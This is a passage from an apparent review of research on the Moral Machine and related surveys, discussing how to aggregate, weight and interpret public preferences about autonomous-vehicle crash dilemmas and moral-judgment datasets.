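Their second objection concerns dishonest answers. Suppose each group can report any weights it likes and wants the average to match its true ones. The majority can always achieve an exact match by exaggerating in the direction opposite to the minority's report. A 30 percent minority does best to report weights at right angles to the majority's true ones, and the majority then cancels the effect by tilting its report about 25 degrees the other way. In any such equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing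 its report alone, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups' true weights are nearly opposite, about 155 degrees or more apart in this case, there is no equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't need to conspire, provided they know the group sizes and the direction of the average.

This probably did not happen on the Moral Machine. Its visitors answered random dilemmas instead of submitting weights, and they could not see the average as it formed. The objection would matter more if a government announced that it would use the next survey to program cars.

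Feffer and colleagues find faults in other methods too. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in their two-group setting the majority always gets its way, even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, gives a 30 percent minority its way 30 percent of the time and gives nobody a reason to lie. Economists have found it unattractive because it leaves so much to chance. For cars, a single draw would let one stranger's preferences govern every crash, while a new draw each time could make two identical crashes end differently. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people with conflicting values may need to discuss them, and that no formula will replace this discussion.

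### Other ways to share out decisions

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, answer the first objection with a different average. The ordinary mean minimises the squared straight-line distance to people's arrows. Their angular mean minimises the squared angle. With two groups at an angle θ and a minority of 30 percent, it looks for the angle φ from the majority's arrow that makes this sum smallest:

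0.7 × φ² + 0.3 × (θ − φ)²

The answer is φ = 0.3 × θ, so the minority wins exactly 30 percent of disputes in every row of the table. Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, if the differences between options are evenly spread in all directions, each group agrees with the resulting rule in at least its own share of comparisons over the long run.

This guarantee covers all comparisons, including those on which everyone agrees, so it is easier to satisfy than the standard that Feffer and colleagues use. At 90 degrees the ordinary mean already satisfies it, because the mean agrees with the minority in 63 percent of all dilemmas, though in only 26 percent of disputed ones. The guarantee also takes people's weights as given, so it does not protect against dishonest reports.

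The compromise can be strange when groups are exactly opposed. Suppose they differ only on age, and 70 percent favour the young as firmly as 30 percent favour the old. The angular mean lies 54 degrees from the majority's arrow, so it must put a large weight on some other feature that neither group cares about. The old then win 30 percent of the time, in proportion to their support, but they win because of something like which side of the road they are on, much as if a lottery had decided.

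Whether this matters in practice depends on how much people disagree. Baharav and colleagues compared five methods of combining the weights of 137 Moral Machine voters. The average angle between two voters was only 21 degrees, and the ordinary and angular means were 0.03 degrees apart. Under all five methods, even the worst-off voter agreed with the combined rule on about 81 percent of comparisons. If those weights are accurate, the minority objection has little force for this sample as a whole.

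The researchers then kept only the two features on which voters differed most. This left some voters directly opposed, and the methods now gave different results. The researchers scored each method by how often it agreed with its worst-off voter, where 1 means exactly that voter's proportional share, or one in 137 comparisons. The ordinary mean scored 0.4 and the angular mean 1.9, which is agreement on about 1.4 percent of comparisons. The angular mean is proportional, yet that voter would hardly notice the difference. A method that adjusts its concessions within each batch of ten options scored 30, or about 22 percent agreement. But a car that must choose between two outcomes has no batch across which to spread concessions.

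Another approach lets minorities block options. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options society should consent to, instead of which single option should win. Each person reports how good every option is and which ones are acceptable. In one of their methods, a group can veto an option if all its members find it unacceptable and agree that enough of the others are better. The larger the group, the fewer better options its members must agree on. For example, if 30 percent of people agree on which two of ten options are worst and find both unacceptable, they can block both.

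The veto does not protect minorities when it is applied to a single crash. With only two outcomes, the alternative to the one a group wants to block makes up half of the options, so the formula gives a veto only to groups of more than half the population. The method makes more sense for choosing between policies before any crash occurs. The public could be given ten candidate sets of weights, and a minority could veto those it found intolerable. Dong and colleagues leave the choice among the surviving options to a later decision.

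## Whose preferences do the data describe?

Any rule that researchers derive from the Moral Machine reflects the people who chose to visit the site. Only about a quarter of them gave Awad and colleagues demographic information, in an optional survey. About 71 percent of these were men, 27 percent were women and 2 percent gave another answer. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Similarly, *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that most of the 463,675 people in the released survey file were under 30 and that many placed themselves in the political middle.

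Awad and colleagues defend the sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars and will probably buy them first. That would mean only 28 percent of those people are women, which Awad and colleagues admit is hard to verify. Early buyers are also the wrong population for some purposes. Their preferences may be a good guide to what will sell, but they exclude the preferences of people who will never own a driverless car and could still be hit by one.

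An unbalanced sample skews the results only if the groups in it have different preferences. When Awad and colleagues analysed six personal characteristics together, one of the largest differences was that men were less inclined than women to spare female characters. The *Nature* paper gives this difference as "0.06%", but the figure appears to be a coefficient on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6 percentage points. This would equal 0.12 on the AMCE scale, where each percentage point corresponds to 0.02. Raising women's share of the sample from 28 to 50 percent would therefore increase the AMCE for sparing women by only about 0.03. None of the six characteristics divided respondents into groups with opposite preferences.

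### Matching American respondents to the census

Correcting for one characteristic at a time can miss combinations, such as a surplus of young men with low incomes. Post-stratification reweights a sample so that its mix of combinations matches a census. Awad and colleagues did this for the United States only, in four steps:

1. They took the American respondents aged 15 to 75 who had completed the survey, except those whose education was "vocational training" or "other".
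2. They sorted these people by six age bands, two genders, five income bands and five levels of education, which makes 6 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 300 cells.
3. They sorted 15 million records from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey into the same cells. The census records filled all 300, but the Moral Machine sample filled only 280. They dropped the 20 empty cells, which held less than 4 percent of the census records.
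4. They divided each cell's share of the census records by its share of the Moral Machine sample, used the result to weight the answers of everyone in the cell, and estimated the nine AMCEs again.

Suppose women over 65 with a certain income and education make up 1 percent of the census records but 0.1 percent of the sample. Each of them counts ten times. If a cell of young men makes up 1 percent of the records and 5 percent of the sample, each man counts 0.2 times. One of the women has as much influence as 50 of the men, so a few unusual people in a sparse cell can affect the result.

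The five strongest preferences kept their order and changed only slightly. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest of the nine, changed noticeably. The 20 missing cells could not have overturned the main results either. Even if everyone in them always spared the old, the AMCE for age would fall only from 0.49 to about 0.43.

The method assumes that the respondents in a cell answer as others in that cell would have. But a 70-year-old woman who enjoys an online game about fatal crashes may think differently from another woman of the same age, income and education who would never open it. Weighting can't correct for this, because the second woman's answers aren't in the data. Weighting also changed the results little because, among those who did visit, preferences varied little with the four characteristics. This suggests that imbalances in age, gender, income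 and education had little effect on the results, but it doesn't rule out bias from whatever else draws people to the site. Awad and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong, and they did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries.

### Should Luxembourg count as much as China?

The worldwide averages also depend on how countries are weighted. The largest national sample supplies nearly a fifth of all respondents. Awad and colleagues discuss weighting countries by the number of responses received, equally, or by population.

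Suppose that an invented Country A has 10 million inhabitants and 80,000 respondents, and an invented Country B has 90 million inhabitants and 20,000 respondents. Every respondent makes the same number of decisions. The AMCE for sparing more characters is 0.50 in both countries, while the AMCE for sparing the young is 0.60 in A and 0.40 in B.

| Weighting | Weight of A | Weight of B | Combined AMCE for the young | Stronger preference |
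|---|---|---|---|---|
| By responses | 80% | 20% | 0.56 | Sparing the young |
| Equally | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | Neither |
| By population | 10% | 90% | 0.42 | Sparing more characters |

The ranking has reversed, although nobody in either country has changed their mind. The published global results use the first method. Awad and colleagues consider all three methods justifiable but open to criticism. Weighting countries equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as a populous country, while weighting them by population favours countries such as China and India. The last two methods also assume that a country's respondents resemble its other inhabitants. If Country B's 20,000 respondents are mostly students in the capital, population weighting still treats them as representative of the country's 90 million people.

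Dong and colleagues counted each country equally when they tested their methods for collective consent on Moral Machine data. They fitted a model to each country's answers and treated its 24 weights as a single voter. A country approves a policy if the two agree on more than half of the dilemmas on which the country has a strong opinion. Using a single voter per country removes disagreement within the country before the vote, which limits what such a test can show about protecting minorities.

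### How 130 countries became three clusters

Awad and colleagues also looked for groups of countries with similar preferences. They calculated the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and converted them to z-scores:

z = (country's AMCE − average across countries) ÷ standard deviation across countries

A z-score of 1 means that a country is one standard deviation above the average. The team treated each country's nine z-scores as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between every pair of countries. It then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree with three large branches near the top.

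The team called these branches Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western branch contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern branch includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern branch combines Latin America with France and some former French territories. The names are only approximate, as a finer division of the same tree groups Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar with the United States, and Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia with France.

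Compared with the other clusters, the Southern countries have a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The Eastern countries have a weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who cross legally are about equally strong in all three clusters.

The clusters depend partly on the minimum sample size. For a country with only 100 respondents, the AMCE for fitness is uncertain by about 0.12 either way, while across countries it ranges only from about 0.05 to 0.25. Chance alone could place such a country almost anywhere in that range, yet the clustering weights it as heavily as a country with hundreds of thousands of respondents.

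The team also had to choose a linkage method, the rule that decides which clusters to merge next. Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their two most distant members, average linkage takes the mean distance between all their members, and Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the variation within clusters. The team chose Ward's method after comparing the options on two indices that give higher scores to compact, well-separated clusters. With three clusters, however, k-means, which doesn't produce a tree, scored best on one index, and average linkage scored best on the other. Ward's method did better on the second index with larger numbers of clusters.

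To check the result, the team cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine cultural groups of the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as Protestant, Confucian and Latin American. The clusters' "purity", the proportion of countries that belong to the most common cultural group in their cluster, was 0.59 (63 of 107 countries). When each cluster had to be paired with a different cultural group, the proportion that matched was 0.54 (58 countries). Both figures are far higher than in 1,000 random groupings, so the clusters are clearly related to culture. Still, about four countries in ten fall outside the main cultural group of their cluster, and the test used nine clusters, whereas the paper emphasises three.

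Translation does not seem to explain the pattern, because the clusters were nearly the same when the team used only answers from people who relied on the pictures without opening the written description.

### Why small differences look large

Standardising the nine preferences as z-scores gives them all the same spread. Across countries, the AMCE for staying on course runs from about zero to 0.09, while the one for humans over pets runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. Without standardising, the preference for humans over pets would have far more influence on the clusters than the preference for staying on course.

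Z-scores can make a tiny difference between countries look as large as a substantial one. Suppose the standard deviation across countries is 0.02 for staying on course and 0.08 for sparing humans over pets. Two countries with AMCEs of 0.02 and 0.06 for staying on course are then two standard deviations apart, as are two countries with AMCEs of 0.44 and 0.60 for sparing humans over pets. Yet respondents in the first pair let the car go straight in 51 and 53 percent of decisions, while those in the second spare the humans in 72 and 80 percent. The *Nature* paper's chart of the three clusters uses z-scores, so it would show both gaps as equal.

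The Moral Machine's results website uses a different scale that is even easier to misread. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), it ranks 117 countries and scores them from 0 for the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. For sparing more characters, Japan scores 0.00, China 0.21, Mexico 0.53 and the United States 0.68. The lowest national AMCEs for this preference are around 0.4, so Japanese respondents still spared the larger group in about 70 percent of decisions, whereas indifference to the number of deaths would give 50 percent. The highest AMCEs are around 0.6, or 80 percent, so the whole scale from 0 to 1 covers only about ten percentage points.

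### Do outside correlations show that the sample is representative?

Awad and colleagues also report that their national results correlate with independent facts about the same countries. They call this a good sign for the data's reliability, despite the self-selected sample. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the countries in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

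| Moral Machine measure | Outside measure | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more characters | Individualism | 87 | 0.50 |
| Distance from the United States on all nine preferences | Cultural distance from the United States | 72 | 0.49 |
| Sparing the young | Individualism | 87 | 0.43 |
| Sparing people of higher status | Income inequality | 98 | 0.41 |
| Sparing those who cross legally | Rule of law | 122 | 0.30 |
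| Sparing women | Women's health and survival relative to men's | 104 | 0.29 |

The measure of cultural distance comes from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. A correlation of 0.49 is moderate. In a separate analysis of 65 countries, cultural and geographic distance together explained 18 percent of the variation in how much countries' Moral Machine preferences differed from those of the United States.

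These correlations are evidence that the differences between countries aren't just noise, but they are poor evidence that the sample is representative, because a bias shared by all countries would not affect them. Suppose visitors to the site in every country favour the young by 0.10 more than their compatriots do. Every national AMCE for age would be off by 0.10, but the ranking of countries and the correlation with individualism would not change. A shared bias is quite likely when the same kind of website attracts young men in many countries.

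Self-selection can also create a correlation. Awad and colleagues raise this possibility for income inequality, because people of high status may be overrepresented in the sample, especially in unequal countries, and may favour characters like themselves. The correlation of 0.41 would then reflect who answered in each country rather than what its population thinks. The individualism scores have a similar weakness, since they come largely from IBM employees. But random error in small national samples usually weakens correlations, so some of the real relationships may be stronger than those in the table.

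### Trolley problems around the world

In Awad and colleagues' 2020 study of 70,000 visitors, approval in all 42 countries was highest for the ordinary side track, lower for the loop and lowest for pushing a man off a footbridge. But the level of approval varied widely between countries. American respondents were among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in the East. Studies that compare only these countries may therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West.

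Average approval for pushing the man was 51 percent, compared with 11 percent in an earlier online survey by Hauser and colleagues. Awad and colleagues asked what the man on the bridge "should" do, while the earlier survey asked what was permissible. They also cite evidence that younger generations accept the sacrifice more readily, but acknowledge that their sample's demographics may also have raised the figure. Of the roughly 20,000 people who answered the survey, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent were college-educated. They also leaned left and were not very religious. Because they were recruited through the Moral Machine website, the study is not an independent check on who used it.

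Awad and colleagues suggest that the universal order results from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this. Young, educated people who find the same website may share more culture than their countries do.

A separate project provides a better test of the order. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated American experiments in 45 countries and reported the results for Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. In all three, people objected more when the agent used personal force. In the Western cluster, force mattered more when the agent also intended the harm, but the evidence for this was inconclusive in the other two. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of such research, respondents in all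 45 countries were more willing to sacrifice one person with a switch than by pushing.

Bago and colleagues found no strong link between individualism and people's judgments. This doesn't contradict the Moral Machine's correlation of 0.50, which is between individualism and the preference for sparing more characters in a crash, but it is a reason not to assume the correlation holds for moral dilemmas in general.

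A survey of 45 countries still leaves out much of humanity if its respondents are the people who are easy to reach. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, where Indigenous participants were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save several. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, by contrast, reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua. A web survey would reach few people in either group, and "non-Western" is evidently too broad a category to predict what they think.

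### Car dilemmas with other samples

Researchers have repeated the car dilemmas in fewer countries. The seven studies in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* involved people in the United States and Denmark. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* compared Britain with Japan and found that Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians. The paper calls this consistent with the Moral Machine's division between West and East. But this preference is one of the two that hardly differed between the Moral Machine's clusters, so the result applies to Japan and Britain rather than to East and West in general.

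Bigman and Gray's *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) came closest to a check with a representative sample. They recruited about 1,500 people each in the United States and Britain, aiming to match the national mix of age, gender and ethnicity. They later relaxed the age targets, so the American sample had 328 people older than 58 instead of the planned 467. They also excluded 647 people, or 22 percent of the combined sample, for failing attention checks, which may have made the sample even less representative.

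Of those who remained, 1,129 faced forced choices between two groups. Bigman and Gray report that the results closely matched the Moral Machine's global preferences, which is good evidence that the direction of those preferences does not depend on a sample of young men. The strength of the preferences matched much less closely. When asked to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent of these respondents saved the women. In the Moral Machine, the highest national AMCEs for sparing women are around 0.3, which corresponds to sparing them in about 65 percent of decisions.

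The difference in method probably explains much of this gap. Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time, so their respondents didn't have to weigh gender against anything else, whereas a Moral Machine respondent might also be thinking about a red light or the passengers. Their check therefore can't show whether a representative sample would have produced the same AMCEs on the Moral Machine's dilemmas, and it covers only two of the 130 countries.

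## Do forced choices show what people want machines to do?

People who think a car should ignore the sex of its victims can't say so on the Moral Machine, and they couldn't in Bigman and Gray's forced-choice survey either. In the other half of that experiment, Bigman and Gray put the same questions to another 1,223 people from their British and American samples, and most of them chose an added option to ignore such differences.

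### What people chose when they could choose equality

The survey had eight questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species. The question on age asked whether to program self-driving cars to kill children and save elderly people, to kill elderly people and save children, or to treat the lives of both equally. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the figures for age and number from Bigman and Gray's supplementary tables.

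| Question | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% treat equally |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% treat equally, 22.2% save children |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% treat equally, 60.0% save more |

Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about the number of lives. Bigman and Gray conclude that people appear to want lives treated unequally because of the Moral Machine's format. They ask what would happen if it made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but it wouldn't follow that people want cars to discriminate by race.

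The answers about group size are hard to take at face value. Almost nobody who had to choose between two groups would save the smaller one, yet two in five of those who were also offered equal treatment chose it. If equal treatment means a coin toss, the car would kill the larger group half the time. Paulo and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. Equal treatment was the only option that didn't mention killing, so some respondents may have assumed that nobody would die.

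Bigman and Gray had anticipated this kind of problem. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the attribute in question. The share who chose it fell to 17.9 percent for number and 61.1 percent for age, but it was still 92.6 percent for gender, 88.8 percent for fitness and 84.7 percent for status. On lawfulness, 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The first study's sample was roughly matched to the population, while this one came from an ordinary online panel, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop.

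In a third study, 993 Americans chose between a car whose decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and one whose decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Most (89.9 percent) chose the first car. This is weak evidence about age in particular, because participants had to accept or reject all the personal features together, even if they wanted to protect children but not executives.

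### The Moral Machine team replies

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, first objected to the wording. They argued that "treat equally" sounds kind, but that it would be equally accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that Bigman and Gray's own rewording, which went only part of the way towards that description, cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

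They also argue that Moral Machine users could have treated people equally if they wanted to. Every scenario varied at least two attributes, so someone who thought age was irrelevant could have decided by the traffic light or the direction of the car. If millions had done this, age would have ranked at the bottom of the list.

For a rough comparison, suppose that participants in Bigman and Gray's second study who wanted to ignore an attribute would split evenly on it in the Moral Machine's dilemmas, and that the rest would always follow their stated preference. The AMCE would then be the share who favour one side minus the share who favour the other. For age, that is 38.8 percent minus 0.1 percent, or 0.39.

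| Preference | AMCE implied by the second study | Moral Machine AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| More characters over fewer | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | At most 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Young over old | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Higher over lower status | At most 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fit over large | At most 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Women over men | At most 0.07 | 0.12 |

On age, fitness and gender, the two studies disagree much less than their headlines suggest. An AMCE of 0.12 for women would result if respondents ignored gender in 88 percent of decisions and always saved the women in the rest. Status is an exception, because even if everyone with a preference favoured people of high status, the implied figure would be less than half of the Moral Machine's.

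The team's unpublished data point to the same exception. After their 13 dilemmas, users who agreed to answer more questions saw nine sliders. The slider for age, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant treating the two equally. More than 99 percent of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, giving the team answers from 585,531 people. Equality was the most common position on gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, but not on species, number, age or lawfulness, where the answers leaned clearly to one side. These results fit the strong and weak preferences in the *Nature* paper. The exception was status, where users who had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas mostly set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues think that the dilemmas may have exposed a bias that these users would not want a car to act on.

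The sliders are also flawed, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the users who had moved the slider in question, but that count still includes people who moved it only slightly and stopped well short of the midpoint.

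Bigman and Gray's evidence is convincing on gender, fitness and status, where large majorities rejected discrimination under both wordings. The slider responses are good evidence that the preferences for more lives and for legal crossing don't come only from forcing a choice. The two sides still disagree about age, and a later experiment widened the range of answers.

### Equal treatment is not yet an instruction

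In a dilemma where someone must be hit, a car programmed to treat people equally still needs a rule for choosing the victim. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish that rule from impartiality, which only forbids the car to consider personal characteristics. If the car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, it can stay on course and still be impartial. The woman then dies because of where she was standing, whereas a random draw would have given both the same chance of surviving.

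They gave 102 people three dilemmas, each in three versions. Depending on the version, the third option was no longer "treat equally" but to stay on course, to choose at random, or to alternate between killing one type of person and killing the other. Respondents chose this impartial option 90 percent of the time when the dilemma was between a man and a woman, 74 percent between a doctor and a homeless person, and 41 percent between a child and an elderly person. Staying on course was the most popular, chosen 76 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for random choice and 61 percent for alternation.

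Roughly 59 percent of answers favoured saving the young, compared with 22 and 39 percent in the two earlier studies, which Bigman also co-wrote. The new sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gaps this large. People seem more likely to favour treating young and old equally when the question is abstract than when they read what the car would do.

Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that different formats bring out "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, offers some support. In six studies with 719 people, they found that changing how they asked the question could reverse which of two actions in a sacrificial dilemma people judged more moral, much as shoppers' preferences can reverse.

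### Do people give the same answer twice?

A person with a settled preference should express the same preference a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Between 8 and 20 percent reversed their judgment of whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

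Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), who report those percentages in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, also studied choices about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Their larger study analysed answers from 52 people, who answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, so a person who finished the study judged each of those pairs 20 times. The researchers disguised the repeats by switching which side of the screen each patient appeared on and shuffling the order of their features.

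Stability here is the share of a person's answers that match their more frequent choice. Someone who picks the same patient 18 times out of 20 is 90 percent stable. The score can't fall below 50 percent, and someone who answered all 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59 percent.

Stability was at least 99 percent for three pairs with an obvious answer and averaged 86 to 88 percent for three contested pairs. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited 5 years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years and work longer hours, but was obese, had no dependents and had waited 3 years. Respondents chose the first patient 52.9 percent of the time. Only about a quarter to two-fifths of people never changed their answer on a given contested pair, and only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

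These figures suggest that two answers by the same person to a contested pair would agree about 80 percent of the time. That is close to the 77 percent that Clayton and colleagues found in political surveys that repeated questions only minutes later. So people can be this inconsistent without changing their values between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues and *Moral Change or Noise?* repeat dilemmas both within a session and across days, which helps to distinguish a slip from a change of mind.

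Haste doesn't seem to be the cause. On the pair just described, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. Slower answers were also no more stable. Across all six pairs, stability was 93.1 percent for all answers and 92.1 percent for those that took at least nine seconds. The best predictor of instability was a close call. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and on the contested pairs people were less stable when the two patients' total scores were similar. In a blog post about their study, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that sacrificial dilemmas, which are difficult by design, were not unusually unstable compared with other moral questionnaires. Difficulty may therefore explain which dilemmas people waver on, but not why moral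 answers waver in general.

Instability causes more trouble for models of individuals than for averages. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4 percent for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to so few answers, because even models of an imaginary respondent who followed one fixed rule agreed on only 88.6 percent. The remaining gap of nine points probably reflects real inconsistency. Asking only easy questions would not solve the problem, since close calls provide the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

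### Letting respondents toss a coin

People who waver over a choice may not want to decide at all. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested this with 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30 percent).

An analyst then has to decide how to count the coin tosses. For each question, the researchers identified the patient who received more votes. The table shows these patients' combined share of the vote across all questions.

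| Coin tosses | Votes for the more popular patient | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | 751 of 900 | 83.4% |
| Available but discarded | 581 of 655 | 88.7% |
| Available and split evenly | 718.5 of 930 | 77.3% |

Neither method reproduces the forced-choice result, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the answers that would have been coin tosses must have gone to the more popular patient when a coin toss wasn't an option. Most of the undecided people therefore had a leaning. A forced choice captures that leaning but doesn't distinguish it from a firm conviction.

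Letting people toss a coin can change the result even when one patient would win a forced choice by a large margin. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. An overwhelming majority gave the kidney to the first when they had to choose, but most tossed a coin when they could. An algorithm trained on the forced choices would learn to always choose the patient who has one fewer drink a week.

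The researchers also modelled why people decline to choose. Their models give each of the three responses a score and turn the scores into probabilities:

P(response) = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all three responses

In the simplest version, the score for choosing patient A is A's value minus B's, the score for choosing B is the reverse, and the score for tossing a coin is a fixed number. If that number is 0.5, the chance of a coin toss is 45 percent when the patients are equally valuable and 18 percent when their values differ by 2. In other versions, people hesitate when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, or when each is better in some respect.

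A second survey gave 132 people 40 questions each, and 106 of them tossed a coin at least once. Among these 106, the version based on close calls fitted best for 29 people, and the version in which both patients seem deserving fitted best for 22. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people hesitate, fitted best for 30, and the standard model of choice for only 5. Each model was fitted to 20 of a person's answers and tested on the other 20, so the best-fitting model for any one person is uncertain. But the spread is evidence against the usual assumption that people are undecided only when the options are about equally good. Someone who hesitates because both patients deserve to live may want a lottery, or may want somebody else to take responsibility, and it isn't obvious that a machine should treat the two wishes alike.

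### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

The Moral Machine shows every crash from the outside. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* tested whether the viewpoint matters by asking some respondents to imagine themselves as the passenger and others as the pedestrian. Respondents were more likely to save the person whose role they imagined. The seven studies also found that people who decided quickly and intuitively were more willing to sacrifice the passenger than those who deliberated.

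An observer's view may be the fairest basis for rules, since an observer has nothing to gain. It is a worse guide to what people will accept as car owners or pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents were reluctant to buy the kind of car they approved of, and surveying people only as observers would miss that reluctance.

### Can a popular preference be wrong?

Even a stable, considered preference would not settle how a car ought to behave. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, said that the public recommends some unethical actions, "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". The philosopher John Harris, with whom Savulescu and colleagues partly agree, compares the Moral Machine to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. Harris thinks public morality develops slowly from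 history, art and experience, and that the site collects snap reactions instead.

Harris also appeals to the law. In an English case of 1884, shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to save themselves were convicted of murder. Harris infers that nobody may program a car to kill innocent people out of necessity.

Paulo and colleagues (2024) think this objection is too weak to justify dismissing the data. Democracies can change their laws, and public preferences may legitimately influence those changes within constitutional limits. The sailors also acted in an emergency, whereas a legislature can consider crashes years in advance. On expertise, the chapter cites research in which the order and wording of cases swayed professional philosophers too. Paulo and colleagues accept, however, that some majorities should carry no weight. If 70 percent of a population is elderly and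 votes to save the elderly, the result reflects who voted more than what is right.

The preference for sparing executives over homeless people would make a particularly bad rule. The philosophical objection applies fully to it, and the slider data suggest that many people who expressed it in the dilemmas would reject it as a policy. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, has said that the team included status and fitness partly to make clear that people "shouldn't blindly follow" the results.

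Bonnefon's defence of the project is more modest than the position Harris attacks. Bonnefon does not object to trusting specialists, but regrets that Germany's ethics commission gave citizens no chance to state their preferences, especially as the specialists disagreed. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids cars to weigh human lives by personal characteristics, which rules out favouring children. Legislators can defend that rule whatever the public thinks, but they need to know how much opposition to expect, and estimates of it depend heavily on how the survey question is asked. Bigman and Gray's forced choice implies that 96 percent of the public would oppose the rule, but their two surveys with a third option imply that only 22 or 39 percent would.

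## How are judgments of everyday situations collected and labelled?

A program could assemble the Moral Machine's dilemmas from a list of characters, but people have to write down everyday situations. Hendrycks and colleagues paid workers to invent most of the scenarios in ETHICS. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains one-sentence situations, mostly gathered from websites, and the social rules that apply to them, written by paid annotators. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) uses both stories and verdicts from a Reddit forum. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Commonsense Norm Bank, which merges existing collections, and Delphi, a model trained on it.

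| Dataset | Where the situations come from | Who judges them | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Paid workers; long cases from Reddit | Other paid workers; Reddit voters | One label per item, for clear cases only | Over 130,000 examples |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Titles of forum posts and advice columns; sentences from stories | 137 paid workers | Rules, each with a judgment and an estimate of how many people agree | 104,000 situations, 292,000 rules |
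| Scruples | Reddit posts | Reddit commenters; paid workers for pairs of actions | A count of each verdict | 32,766 posts, 10,000 pairs |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Earlier datasets | The earlier datasets' annotators | A class such as "good" or "bad", and a short phrase | 1.7 million examples |

### Scenarios written to be clear

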